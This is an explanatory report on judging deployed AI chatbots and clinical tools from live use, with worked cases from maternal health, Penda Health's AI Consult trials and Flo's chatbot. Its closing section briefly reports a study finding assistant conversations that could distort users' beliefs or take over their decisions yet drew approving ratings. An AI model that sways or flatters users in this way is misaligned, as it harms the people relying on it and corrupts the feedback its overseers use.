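# Passive evaluation and drift monitoring of AI systems used by vulnerable people

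## What passive evaluation is and what can change after launch

Passive evaluation means judging an AI system by evidence from ordinary use, such as conversation logs, ratings, complaints, staff corrections and the point at which people stop sending messages. Drift monitoring is the part of passive evaluation that tracks changes in the users, their questions, the right answers or the system itself. Both matter most where an error can do serious harm and the person harmed is unlikely to report it, as in services for patients, expectant mothers, smallholder farmers, refugees and people in distress. Many of these services now run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write a new reply to each message.

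In an invented case, a health charity in India plans a WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women. Doctors write 200 test questions with approved answers, covering every danger sign in the national guidelines, and the chatbot passes all 200. When a question describes a severe headache with blurred vision, the chatbot says to go to hospital at once. These symptoms can signal pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure that can kill mother and child. Four months after launch, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant writes, half in Hindi and half in English, that her head has been heavy since morning and there is fog before her eyes. When the chatbot recommends water and rest, she taps the thumbs-up and does not write again.

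The test results were accurate, but the test did not include questions phrased the way this woman asked hers. Real teams face the same problem. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for an Indian WhatsApp platform whose users send short, vague questions in mixed languages. In a 150-item test, the system's triage layer, which picks out urgent messages, recognised 86.7% of emergencies. A later stage could catch some of the rest, but the partners started their pilot (a limited release to real users, meant to decide whether and how to expand) knowing that the triage layer missed some emergencies.

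### Passive and active evaluation

Active evaluation tests a system with inputs chosen by an evaluator, such as the doctors' 200 questions, a public benchmark or simulated users. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users, including a woman 30 weeks pregnant with a headache and blurry vision, to test three WhatsApp health agents already in service. Whether an evaluation is active or passive therefore depends on whether an evaluator or someone who wants help chooses the input, not on whether the system has launched.

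Evaluators who choose the inputs can test a rare emergency a hundred times before any patient faces it. They know the right answer in advance and can ask two versions of a system the same questions. But they can only ask questions someone has thought of. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that static benchmarks can miss failures that appear only in deployment or over longer periods, and that they cannot account for how people interpret an answer and act on it.

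Ordinary use includes questions that nobody thought to test. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups chat transcripts by topic to find "unknown unknowns" in how people use the company's model. But chat logs contain the question and the reply, seldom the right answer, and hardly ever what happened next. A woman may stop writing because she recovered or because she had a seizure, and the log will rarely show which. People who never managed to open the chatbot leave no log. Passive evaluation can also detect a dangerous answer only after someone has received it.

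Each method can provide material for the other. For example, Jha and colleagues tested their chatbot on 781 questions that real users had typed into an older, scripted service that could not answer them.

"Passive evaluation" has no settled definition. Here it covers any judgement of a system that rests on evidence from ordinary use, without test questions. Several established terms overlap with it:

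- Post-deployment monitoring is wider. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, count any kind of measurement after a system enters at least partial operation, which takes in repeated tests. They drew on three workshops and 87 papers and still found the field's terminology "nascent". Some writers stretch "monitoring" further, to metrics that developers track during training, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out.
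- Post-market monitoring is a regulator's term. The EU AI Act prescribes it for high-risk systems, together with the reporting of serious incidents, according to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026).
- Online evaluation is a software team's term for measurement on live traffic. It includes A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions. The team picks the versions and the users still pick the questions, so an A/B test straddles the line between active and passive.

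*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the evidence by origin into data on a model's integration and usage, data on use within an application, and records of impacts and incidents. The hypothetical charity would have all of the application data but only some of the incident records. It would depend on the supplier for information about much of what happens to the model itself.

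### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is a person who, in a given situation, is more likely to be harmed by an error or less able to notice, report or recover from it. Age, illness and language can all make vulnerability more likely, but group membership alone doesn't determine it. A pregnant woman who asks about iron tablets in week 12, with a sister at home who is a nurse, is at little risk from a poor answer, but she is at much greater risk in week 34 if she is alone at night with a severe headache and no other service will reply.

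The definition treats difficulty noticing an error separately from difficulty recovering from it because the two have different causes. Many of the users whom Jha and colleagues describe have trouble interpreting clinical terms, which makes errors harder to notice. They also face long journeys, high costs and a shortage of qualified staff, which make errors harder to recover from. A translated interface would help these users notice errors but would not help them recover.

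A sign-up form cannot permanently identify vulnerable users, because people's situations change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that averages hide them too. Suppose that 2% of the chatbot's users write in a minority dialect, and that its error rate for them rises from 2% to 20% while everyone else's stays at 2%. The overall rate rises from 2% to only 2.36%, a change few dashboards would flag. The Center for Global Development's *The London Convening* reports that experts at a meeting recommended separate metrics to track the needs of a product's most vulnerable users.

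### Four kinds of change

If x is an incoming message and y is the correct answer to it, P(x) is the mix of messages the chatbot receives, and P(y|x) describes which answers are correct for a given message. Dolin and colleagues use this notation for models that predict a diagnosis or a risk score, and they don't cover LLMs. It fits chatbots a little less exactly, because a question in plain language usually has more than one acceptable answer.

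Data drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), compared with a reference period. For example, a radio campaign might bring a chatbot thousands of women from a district where people mix languages. Suppose the chatbot errs on 1% of messages in standard Hindi or English and on 20% of mixed-language messages. If the share of mixed-language messages rises from 5% to 40%, the overall error rate rises from 1.95% to 8.6%, even though the software has not changed.

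Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input, written as a change in P(y|x). Suppose the health ministry lowers the blood-pressure reading at which a pregnant woman should seek care the same day. Women still send the same readings, but a reply that was correct last month is now wrong. The charity's test questions will not reveal this because their approved answers are also out of date, so the chatbot will still get full marks.

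Usage drift is a change in who uses the system, for what purpose, how often or for how long. For example, if the nearest health post closes, women who used to ask the chatbot about diet may begin to rely on it when deciding whether to travel to hospital. Habits also shift without any outside event. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, expect users' prompts and expectations to keep changing as they gain experience with a model.

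Version change is a change in behaviour caused by a new model, prompt, document store or setting, whether the operator or a supplier introduced it. For example, the chatbot's supplier might update the underlying model, after which the replies grow longer and more soothing and the instruction to go to hospital moves from the first line to the last. Abrol, Chia and colleagues write in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* that companies refine most commercial models constantly, so operators should expect such changes. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops named rapid vendor releases as an obstacle to monitoring.

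A simple sum shows how the four relate. Let e(x) be the chance that the reply to message x is wrong, and h(x) the average harm that follows when it is. The expected harm per message is

R = Σ P(x) · e(x) · h(x), summed over all messages x.

Data drift changes P(x), the distribution of messages the system receives. Concept drift changes e(x), the error rate on message x, because the correct answer has changed, and a version change does so because the system's reply has changed. Usage drift can raise the overall risk R even when the messages and error rate are unchanged, because mistakes now have more serious consequences, so a team that tracks only accuracy would miss it.

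In practice, these kinds of drift can overlap. For example, mothers might keep using the chatbot after birth and begin to ask about their babies. The triage policy of Jha and colleagues treats a fever of 102°F as a reason for same-day care in a pregnant woman and as a crisis in a newborn. If x includes the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age, the new questions are new inputs, and the change is data drift. If x is only the words "fever 102, what should I do", the same input now has a different correct answer when the patient is a baby, so the change looks like concept drift in the logs even though medicine has not changed. The underlying cause is usage drift, and the fix is for the chatbot to ask who has the fever.

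### Four levels of success

A chatbot that gives only correct answers might still do no good. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (April 2026), published after work with 30 experts, separates four questions that people tend to merge under "evaluation" and sets a minimum for each.

| Level | Question | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Two or three criteria, including a safety metric; a pass mark for each before deployment; a reference set of at least 30–50 items; expert review of the answers |
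| 2. Product | Does the product engage and retain users? | Automatic event logging; rates of first use and repeated use; conversations with users; A/B tests of improvements |
| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | One outcome that matters for decisions; at least one early-warning indicator of harm; a behavioural measure with a short self-report; a small check outside the platform |
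| 4. Impact | Does it improve health, income or learning? | A comparison with people who lack the product; enough participants, including in subgroups; strict version control; cost data |

A reference set, which the Playbook calls a golden dataset, is a fixed collection of inputs with expert-approved answers that a team uses to compare versions of a system. Passing a set of 30 to 50 items is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a system answers 50 randomly sampled real messages correctly, its true failure rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058), or 9.5% with 30 messages. Experts choose the items in a reference set, so the sample is not random, and the score is even weaker evidence of how the system performs in live use. The set is good for noticing that a new version has broken something that used to work.

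FarmerChat, the advice service that the non-profit Digital Green runs for about 1.6 million smallholder farmers in six countries, shows why good answers do not guarantee that people will use a service, or that using it will help them. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* reports that queries rose by 31% when a telephone company waived data charges for the service, a change unrelated to the quality of the advice. Farmers who opened the app's visual stories had longer sessions, which might reflect interest or confusion. In Kenya, about seven in ten surveyed users reported acting on the advice, but farmers can act on bad advice or do what they would have done anyway. Only a comparison group can show whether the service helps, and Digital Green is now running randomised trials.

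Failure at a lower level predicts failure at higher levels better than success predicts success. Abrol and colleagues note that a product which fails to engage people will often fail to improve their lives. But the maternal chatbot could pass level 1, keep most of its users at level 2, and still lead women at level 3 to wait for its reply before seeking help. The early-warning indicator is meant to detect that last problem. For this chatbot, it might be the share of women who report delaying a hospital visit after a reassuring answer.

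For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organisations in health, justice and social protection and found that most begin with whatever risk worries them most, rather than working through the levels in order. A single signal often belongs to several levels. When users drop off, the cause may be a clumsy interface, a weak model, unclear content or a wrong expectation, and evaluators cannot tell which from the drop-off rate alone.

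### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring runs in a fixed order: collect, detect, review, change, check again.

The charity first collects messages and replies, together with ratings and nurses' corrections, and records the date, language and software version of each exchange. Without the software version, nobody can later tell whether a shift in the data came from a supplier's update or a change in the users.

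To detect a change, the team compares the current period with a reference period and uses statistical tests to separate real shifts from chance. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that complaints alone are unlikely to be enough. The woman with fog before her eyes, for example, gave a thumbs-up. A better sign of a problem would be that replies in her district send fewer women to hospital than replies elsewhere.

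A detected change may be harmless, so people with medical knowledge then review a sample of conversations, including ones that drew no complaint. For predictive models, Dolin and colleagues propose testing first whether the data have shifted, then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable margin, and then which subgroup is affected. This sequence can miss problems in a chatbot, because a version change can make the replies worse while the incoming messages stay the same. Reviewers therefore need to check performance even when the data look steady.

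The response should fit the cause of the change. If a guideline has been revised, the system needs the new document and corrected reference answers. A bad update should be rolled back, and unfamiliar dialect may require further training on local examples. If women have come to depend on the chatbot because a clinic closed, access to a nurse by telephone may matter more than better wording. *AI Application Operations* (2026) recommends runbooks, which are written plans that set out who is responsible, how to assess the problem and when to switch to a fallback or roll back, along with a log that links each response to the signal that prompted it. Not everyone has such a plan, and a participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was unclear what the plan is once somebody detects an anomaly.

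Every repair is a version change, so the team checks the system again. It adds the message about the heavy head and the fog to the reference set, with the answer a doctor would have given, and reruns all the old items in case the repair has broken one of them. Then it checks the logs from that district to see whether the system sends the next woman who writes that way to hospital.

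## How a pilot gathers evidence from live use

AI Consult is a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it in stages from 2024 and gave a version built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to half its clinicians in early 2025. Penda Health gathered evidence differently at each stage of the pilot, and each later stage exposed faults that earlier ones had missed.

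AI Consult is used by clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of training and a supervised internship. Patients never see the tool, but its errors can harm them. About a quarter of the patients are aged four or younger. A parent cannot tell whether the officer has ignored a good warning or followed a bad one, so Penda had to look for most of its evidence in the notes.

### The safety audit and the rule of three

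The first version, released in February 2024, worked only on request. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026) describes a single button that sent the notes to the model with whichever of four prompts the clinician chose. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own quality team audited this version by drawing 100 visits at random and comparing the notes before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes. The team scored each output from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One visit had too few notes to assess. Of the other 99 outputs, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, and none was unsafe.

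That result is weaker than it sounds. If the true share of unsafe outputs is p, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean audit, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 99 outputs, the limit is 3/99, or about 3%. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so if the tool gave advice once in every visit, anywhere from zero to about 12,000 unsafe outputs a year would be consistent with an audit that found none. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, the team would have needed to audit 3,000 outputs and find none unsafe.

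The rule assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers recognise unsafe outputs when they read them. A later review casts doubt on the second assumption. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,469 records that trained physicians examined from July to September 2024, when Penda was still using the on-request version. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, or 7.8%, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes.

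If the true rate was 7.8% at the time of the audit, the chance of drawing 99 outputs without a harmful one was about 1 in 3,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The physicians may have applied a stricter standard than Penda's team, or the tool's use may have changed between the two reviews. Giving each output a single score may also have hidden dangerous lines in otherwise good advice.

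The same review shows why agreement with guidelines is a poor substitute for a safety check. The physicians judged that the advice matched local guidelines in 1,455 of the 1,469 encounters. Only 14 did not match, so at least 101 of the 115 encounters with a harmful recommendation were judged to follow the guidelines. In 118 encounters, the tool fully removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes, but those benefits do not cancel the harms, because different patients receive them.

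Penda decided to test the tool more widely before it had these findings. According to Korom and colleagues, the clean audit gave Penda's leaders the confidence to do so.

### Testing the new version

The audit showed that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background. The new version checks the notes whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow rings a small bell that the clinician may ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

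A yellow alert can lead to a serious diagnosis. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. An alert flagged the baby's fast heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

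Before release, Penda's staff tried to make the new version fail and found that it could trap a clinician in a cycle of pop-ups. If a red alert about an earlier field arrived while the clinician was typing the clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes field. The software then sent the unfinished notes to the model, which could return another red alert because they were unfinished. The engineers stopped the cycle by preventing acknowledgements from triggering a check.

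Other faults involved timing and judgement more than code. An early design checked the notes only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. Red alerts also appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient. The first design displayed nothing when it found no problems, so clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was coming, which was solved by adding a green tick.

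### Release to half the clinicians

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Dividing the staff within each clinic was sensible because the clinics serve different populations, and in a comparison between whole clinics, a difference in patients could have looked like an effect of the tool.

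For the clinicians without access, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, processing live cases and recording its outputs without showing them to anyone involved. A team can use shadow mode before a release to see how a system handles real cases without putting patients at risk, but Penda used it during the release, for comparison. From the records, Penda learned how many red alerts these clinicians would have received and how often they corrected the problem unprompted.

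Shadow mode raises an ethical problem because some of the warnings that nobody sees will be right. One patient in the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The log contained several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues count this death among the cases that the tool might have prevented. A pilot team should decide beforehand whether anyone will read shadow alerts as they arrive. Acting on all of them would invalidate the comparison, but a short list of emergencies that always go to a senior clinician would affect few visits and might save a life.

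The first month was an induction period. Clinicians got used to the tool while Penda kept fixing it, and they received training but were not pressured to act on the alerts. The main analysis excluded this month because results from a product that changes every week don't describe any one version.

Surveys and online discussions during the induction period showed that AI Consult was calling for tests the clinics could not perform and patient history they did not routinely collect. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of an alert about a child's missing blood pressure reading, though Penda does not usually take children's blood pressure. These requests would have been reasonable in a large hospital, so a reviewer who did not know the clinics could easily have approved them.

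Penda also sent staff to every clinic to watch clinicians at work, and they discovered that many clinicians were getting their feedback late. Response times had risen sharply when many requests came in at once, a condition the earlier tests had not reproduced. After engineers reworked the code, the average response took under three seconds. A reviewer who read the late warnings afterwards might have found nothing wrong with them, because the problem was their timing.

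Clinicians could also rate each response. The share of thumbs-down ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later, which fits the other signs that the repairs worked. But clinicians rated only one response in eight, and those who didn't leave ratings may differ from those who did.

The induction period also carried risk. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during it, after AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At the time, the software did not display red alerts reliably and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody can now establish whether the clinician saw the warnings. A team can reasonably wait for live feedback to adjust thresholds and wording, but it should prove that urgent alerts appear, and that it can trace them, before using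 the software with the first real patient.

### The "left in red" rate

AI Consult made more than 8,000 checks a day, far too many for anyone to read. Penda's managers wanted a single measure of whether clinicians were acting on the alerts, and they chose the "left in red" rate. When a clinician corrects the problem behind a red alert, the tool checks the notes again and usually returns yellow or green. A visit counts as left in red if the last check in any category is red.

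At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were leaving about as many problems unresolved as those who could not. This can happen when clinicians do not see the alerts, do not read them, or read them and disagree. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found most of them sound and concluded that it had to persuade clinicians to use them. It appointed respected colleagues as "peer champions", coached people individually and praised those who used the tool well. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. Penda needed shadow mode to rule out a change in the season's illnesses or in the prompts as the cause of the fall.

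The left in red rate is a proxy measure, meaning it is easy to record and stands in for the outcome that matters. It warrants more suspicion than most proxies because the model that gives the advice is also used to judge whether the clinician followed it. If the model is wrong about good care, the rate will improve when clinicians follow its bad advice. Korom and colleagues therefore compared the colour of the last check with the judgement of independent physicians, who read the notes without knowing that the tool existed. The table shows the share of visits in which those physicians found a clinically meaningful error.

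| Category | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours work as a proxy for errors in history, diagnosis and treatment, which become more common from green to yellow to red, but not for errors in investigations (the tests a clinician orders). There were so few red visits in this category that their true error rate could be anywhere from 20% to 41%. But the yellow and green rates are more precise and still almost the same, so small numbers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A manager who used the colours to find clinicians who order the wrong tests would be choosing more or less at random.

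Physicians found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended in green, so a clinic with no visits left in red could still be making many mistakes. The table also compares different visits, so it does not establish that turning a given red alert green improves that patient's care. A clinician can sometimes clear an alert just by adding a sentence to the notes.

### Ranking clinicians by the measure

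During the main period, Penda told each clinician with the tool their "left in red" rate and which tenth of their colleagues it placed them in. Many were surprised by their position. The rate fell from 20% to zero over the study among the best performers (the 10th percentile), and clinicians in the middle of the group also improved considerably. At the 90th percentile, where clinicians left the most alerts unresolved, the rate worsened again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had stopped engaging. If so, the ranking was least effective for the clinicians whose patients had most to gain from it.

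It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the ranking, because Penda introduced it after technical repairs and together with coaching and peer champions. These changes together do seem to have helped. In the induction period, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors and 6% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it, but these differences could be due to chance. In the main period, the figures were 13% and 16%. The reduction in investigation errors went from 14% to 10%, so there was no sign of improvement in the one category where the colours did not track errors. The margins of error for the two periods overlap in all three categories, so the comparisons between periods are suggestive at best.

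Ranking people by a proxy also gives them a reason to improve the proxy in the easiest way available. Under what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. A clinician who wants to clear a red alert can examine the patient again or write a longer note. By the end of the study, the median note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the extra text must describe better care, but some may describe the same care in more detail.

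A clinician could also give in to a wrong alert. In Penda's survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts about injections even after writing that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. In the later trial, an expert panel rated 42 of 1,000 responses with red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A clinician who rightly refuses such advice looks worse in the ranking than one who accepts it. Penda could reduce this pressure by asking clinicians to record why they overrode an alert and by not counting refusals that a senior colleague finds justified.

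Some evidence in the study is consistent with Goodhart's law. The researchers had two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the notes by the same instructions as the physicians. The physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, while the models found 22% and 19% fewer. These clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to satisfy one language model, which Korom and colleagues acknowledge might explain why other models found a larger improvement than the physicians did. The physicians also found fewer errors, so the improvement is unlikely to be entirely cosmetic, though they too could judge only from the notes.

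### What the 2025 study found

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, though the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 10% fewer in investigations.

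These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29%. Korom and colleagues calculate that, at 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits and diagnostic errors in about 22,000.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two of them independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.22 and 0.29 for the four categories. Random disagreement usually makes a difference between groups look smaller, so it is not a reason to dismiss the finding. But it makes the absolute numbers less reliable, since a different panel might have found far fewer errors in both groups. A consistent bias would be more serious. For example, if physicians tend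 to see longer notes as a sign of better care, the tool would score well for making people write more.

The study found no clear benefit in patients' own reports. Penda calls patients eight days after a visit, and 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and about six in ten patients had no recorded answer.

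Whether patients later sought care outside Penda was an even worse guide to quality. They were less likely to do so when a physician judged that they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than when all their medicines were judged appropriate (12.3%). Presumably, many people who expect an antibiotic are content when they get one. A clinic that counted every patient who didn't seek care elsewhere as a success would therefore reward inappropriate prescribing.

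Penda also lets any staff member report a safety concern. Staff filed 12 reports during the study, seven from the group with the tool and five from the group without. Reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice caused harm, but they found three in which it failed to suggest a safer course, including one where a woman in the first three months of pregnancy received a drug she should not have had. Twelve reports are very few compared with the tens of thousands of errors that the physicians' ratings imply. Most of those errors probably did no lasting damage, but staff can report only what they notice, so a lack of reports is poor evidence of safety.

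OpenAI paid for the study, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. The company also chose the physicians on the panel, took part in the analysis and advised Penda on the tool's development. Most of the other authors worked for Penda, and both organisations had an interest in good results. Random assignment and raters who knew nothing about the tool limit how far that interest could affect the ratings. The team published its analysis code but not the patient data. People with an interest in the results still chose which outcomes to emphasise, so an independent trial with an outcome fixed in advance was the natural next step.

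### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports that trial, which randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided which cases counted as failures. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient belonged to.

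Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result was not statistically significant. Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", which is misleading because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

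The raw and adjusted results can show opposite effects when the two groups' patients are divided differently between clinics. Suppose that clinic A treats sicker people than clinic B, and that a tool cuts failures from 4% to 3% at A and from 1% to 0.8% at B. If 3,000 of the 4,000 patients in the tool group attend A, that group has 98 failures. If only 1,000 of the 4,000 patients in the other group attend A, that group has 70. The tool then looks harmful overall, even though it reduces failures at both clinics. The trial's groups were uneven in this way. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw clinicians without the tool and 90 saw clinicians with it, while at Kawangware the numbers were 24 and 329. Adjustment was therefore right, but the benefit it suggests depends on a statistical model and does not appear in the raw counts.

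The trial was also too small to answer the question. Its designers had planned to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

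Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. The team added no incentives to act on the alerts, whereas Korom and colleagues credit their results partly to the seven weeks in which Penda encouraged clinicians to use the tool. In a sample of 1,000 encounters with red alerts, clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195, and the expert panel judged that their decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 716. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended. Unless the new groups matched the old ones, some of the clinicians now working without AI Consult had just spent 11 weeks with it and may have kept habits they learned from it. The 14-day follow-up could also miss longer-term benefits, such as those of finding a heart defect in a baby brought in with a cold.

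As in the earlier study, the panel's review of notes favoured the tool. Across 2,000 encounters, the panel rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths among all participants to AI Consult, although a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

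The trial was more independent of the supplier. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no part in its design, analysis or publication, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

Together, the two studies give good evidence that AI Consult improves what clinicians write and decide, as judged from their notes. They do not establish that patients get better sooner. Agweyu and colleagues regard their result as a benchmark for one model at one time, and OpenAI already had more capable models when the 2025 study came out. A newer model might do better, but Penda would have to test it to find out.

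### When the public uses the chatbot directly

A public chatbot doesn't have a trained person between the model and the patient, as AI Consult does, so a pilot has to limit the risk in other ways. *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (McGee, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes how the health app company Flo did this. The team chose a subject that it considered less dangerous than pregnancy and barred the chatbot from giving diagnoses or emergency advice. It tested the chatbot with invented questions and had five doctors try to provoke bad answers, then released it to about 3% of eligible users. Staff reviewed every response daily until they had read 5,000.

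Flo had built a second model, the "Critic", to reduce the number of conversations clinicians had to read by picking out faulty answers for them to check. In tests on prepared examples, it caught 96% of the faulty answers. Once real users were asking the questions, clinicians found inaccurate or potentially unsafe answers that the Critic had missed. The team concluded that it could not rely on the Critic alone to decide which conversations needed a human reader. If Flo had released the chatbot to everyone based on the test results, the team might not have discovered this until much later.

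Clinicians judged 0.9% of the conversations inaccurate and none likely to cause major harm. By the rule of three, finding none in 5,000 conversations gives an upper limit of 0.06% on the rate of such conversations, or 240 in every 400,000. That is 50 times lower than the limit Penda's audit could establish. But Flo's reviewers saw only the text, not what the women did after reading an answer, and the pilot had no comparison group. The low error rate also cannot be assumed to hold for a service like that of Jha and colleagues, whose chatbot has to recognise emergencies in pregnancy.

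For a wider release, which had not happened by the end of the study, Flo planned to check a random 5% of conversations each week, up to 50, plus any flagged by users or the Critic. If a random sample of 50 contained no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%. A sample of that size can show that a chatbot has become much worse, but to catch rare and serious failures the team would depend on the flags, and therefore on users recognising and reporting bad answers.

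## What user feedback shows and whom it misses

Flo's plan for a wider release relied partly on users to flag bad answers. To flag one, a user has to notice that something is wrong, find a way to report it and think that reporting is worth the trouble. A first-time mother who reads slowly and trusts the chatbot may be less likely to do all this than a nurse asking about her own pregnancy. The people most at risk from an error can therefore also be the least likely to report it.

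An operator can collect at least seven kinds of feedback:

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | The user's first reaction to a reply | Within seconds or minutes | Few people rate, and a wrong answer can please |
| Complaint | A problem the user noticed and bothered to report | Hours to months later | Users who don't know they were misinformed have nothing to complain about |
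| Rephrased question | A reply that missed the point | In the next message | The user may simply have thought of a better question |
| Correction | A particular error the user can name | In the next message | The user may be the one who is wrong |
| Abandonment | The end of contact | Only after a waiting period that the team chooses | Success, boredom, an empty data bundle and serious harm look alike |
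| Request for a person | A need the chatbot did not meet, or a preference for people | During the conversation | Users who don't know they can ask never do |
| Follow-up call | What the user remembers doing, and what happened next | Days or weeks later | People miss calls, forget, or answer politely |

### Ratings and complaints

Ratings are easy to collect, but they cover only a small share of use. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined nine weeks of use of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every reply. The 372 users in the sample had about 6,300 conversations and left ratings in about 120 of them, or 2%. Penda's clinicians rated one response in eight, but they were using the tool at work during a managed pilot.

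Users also tend to rate an answer before they find out whether it was right. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it later, too late for their ratings to reflect the regret. The raters were self-selected, and the study mostly measured the potential for harm. Even so, a team that reviews only thumbs-down conversations would miss many cases like these, and training a model on the ratings could make them more common.

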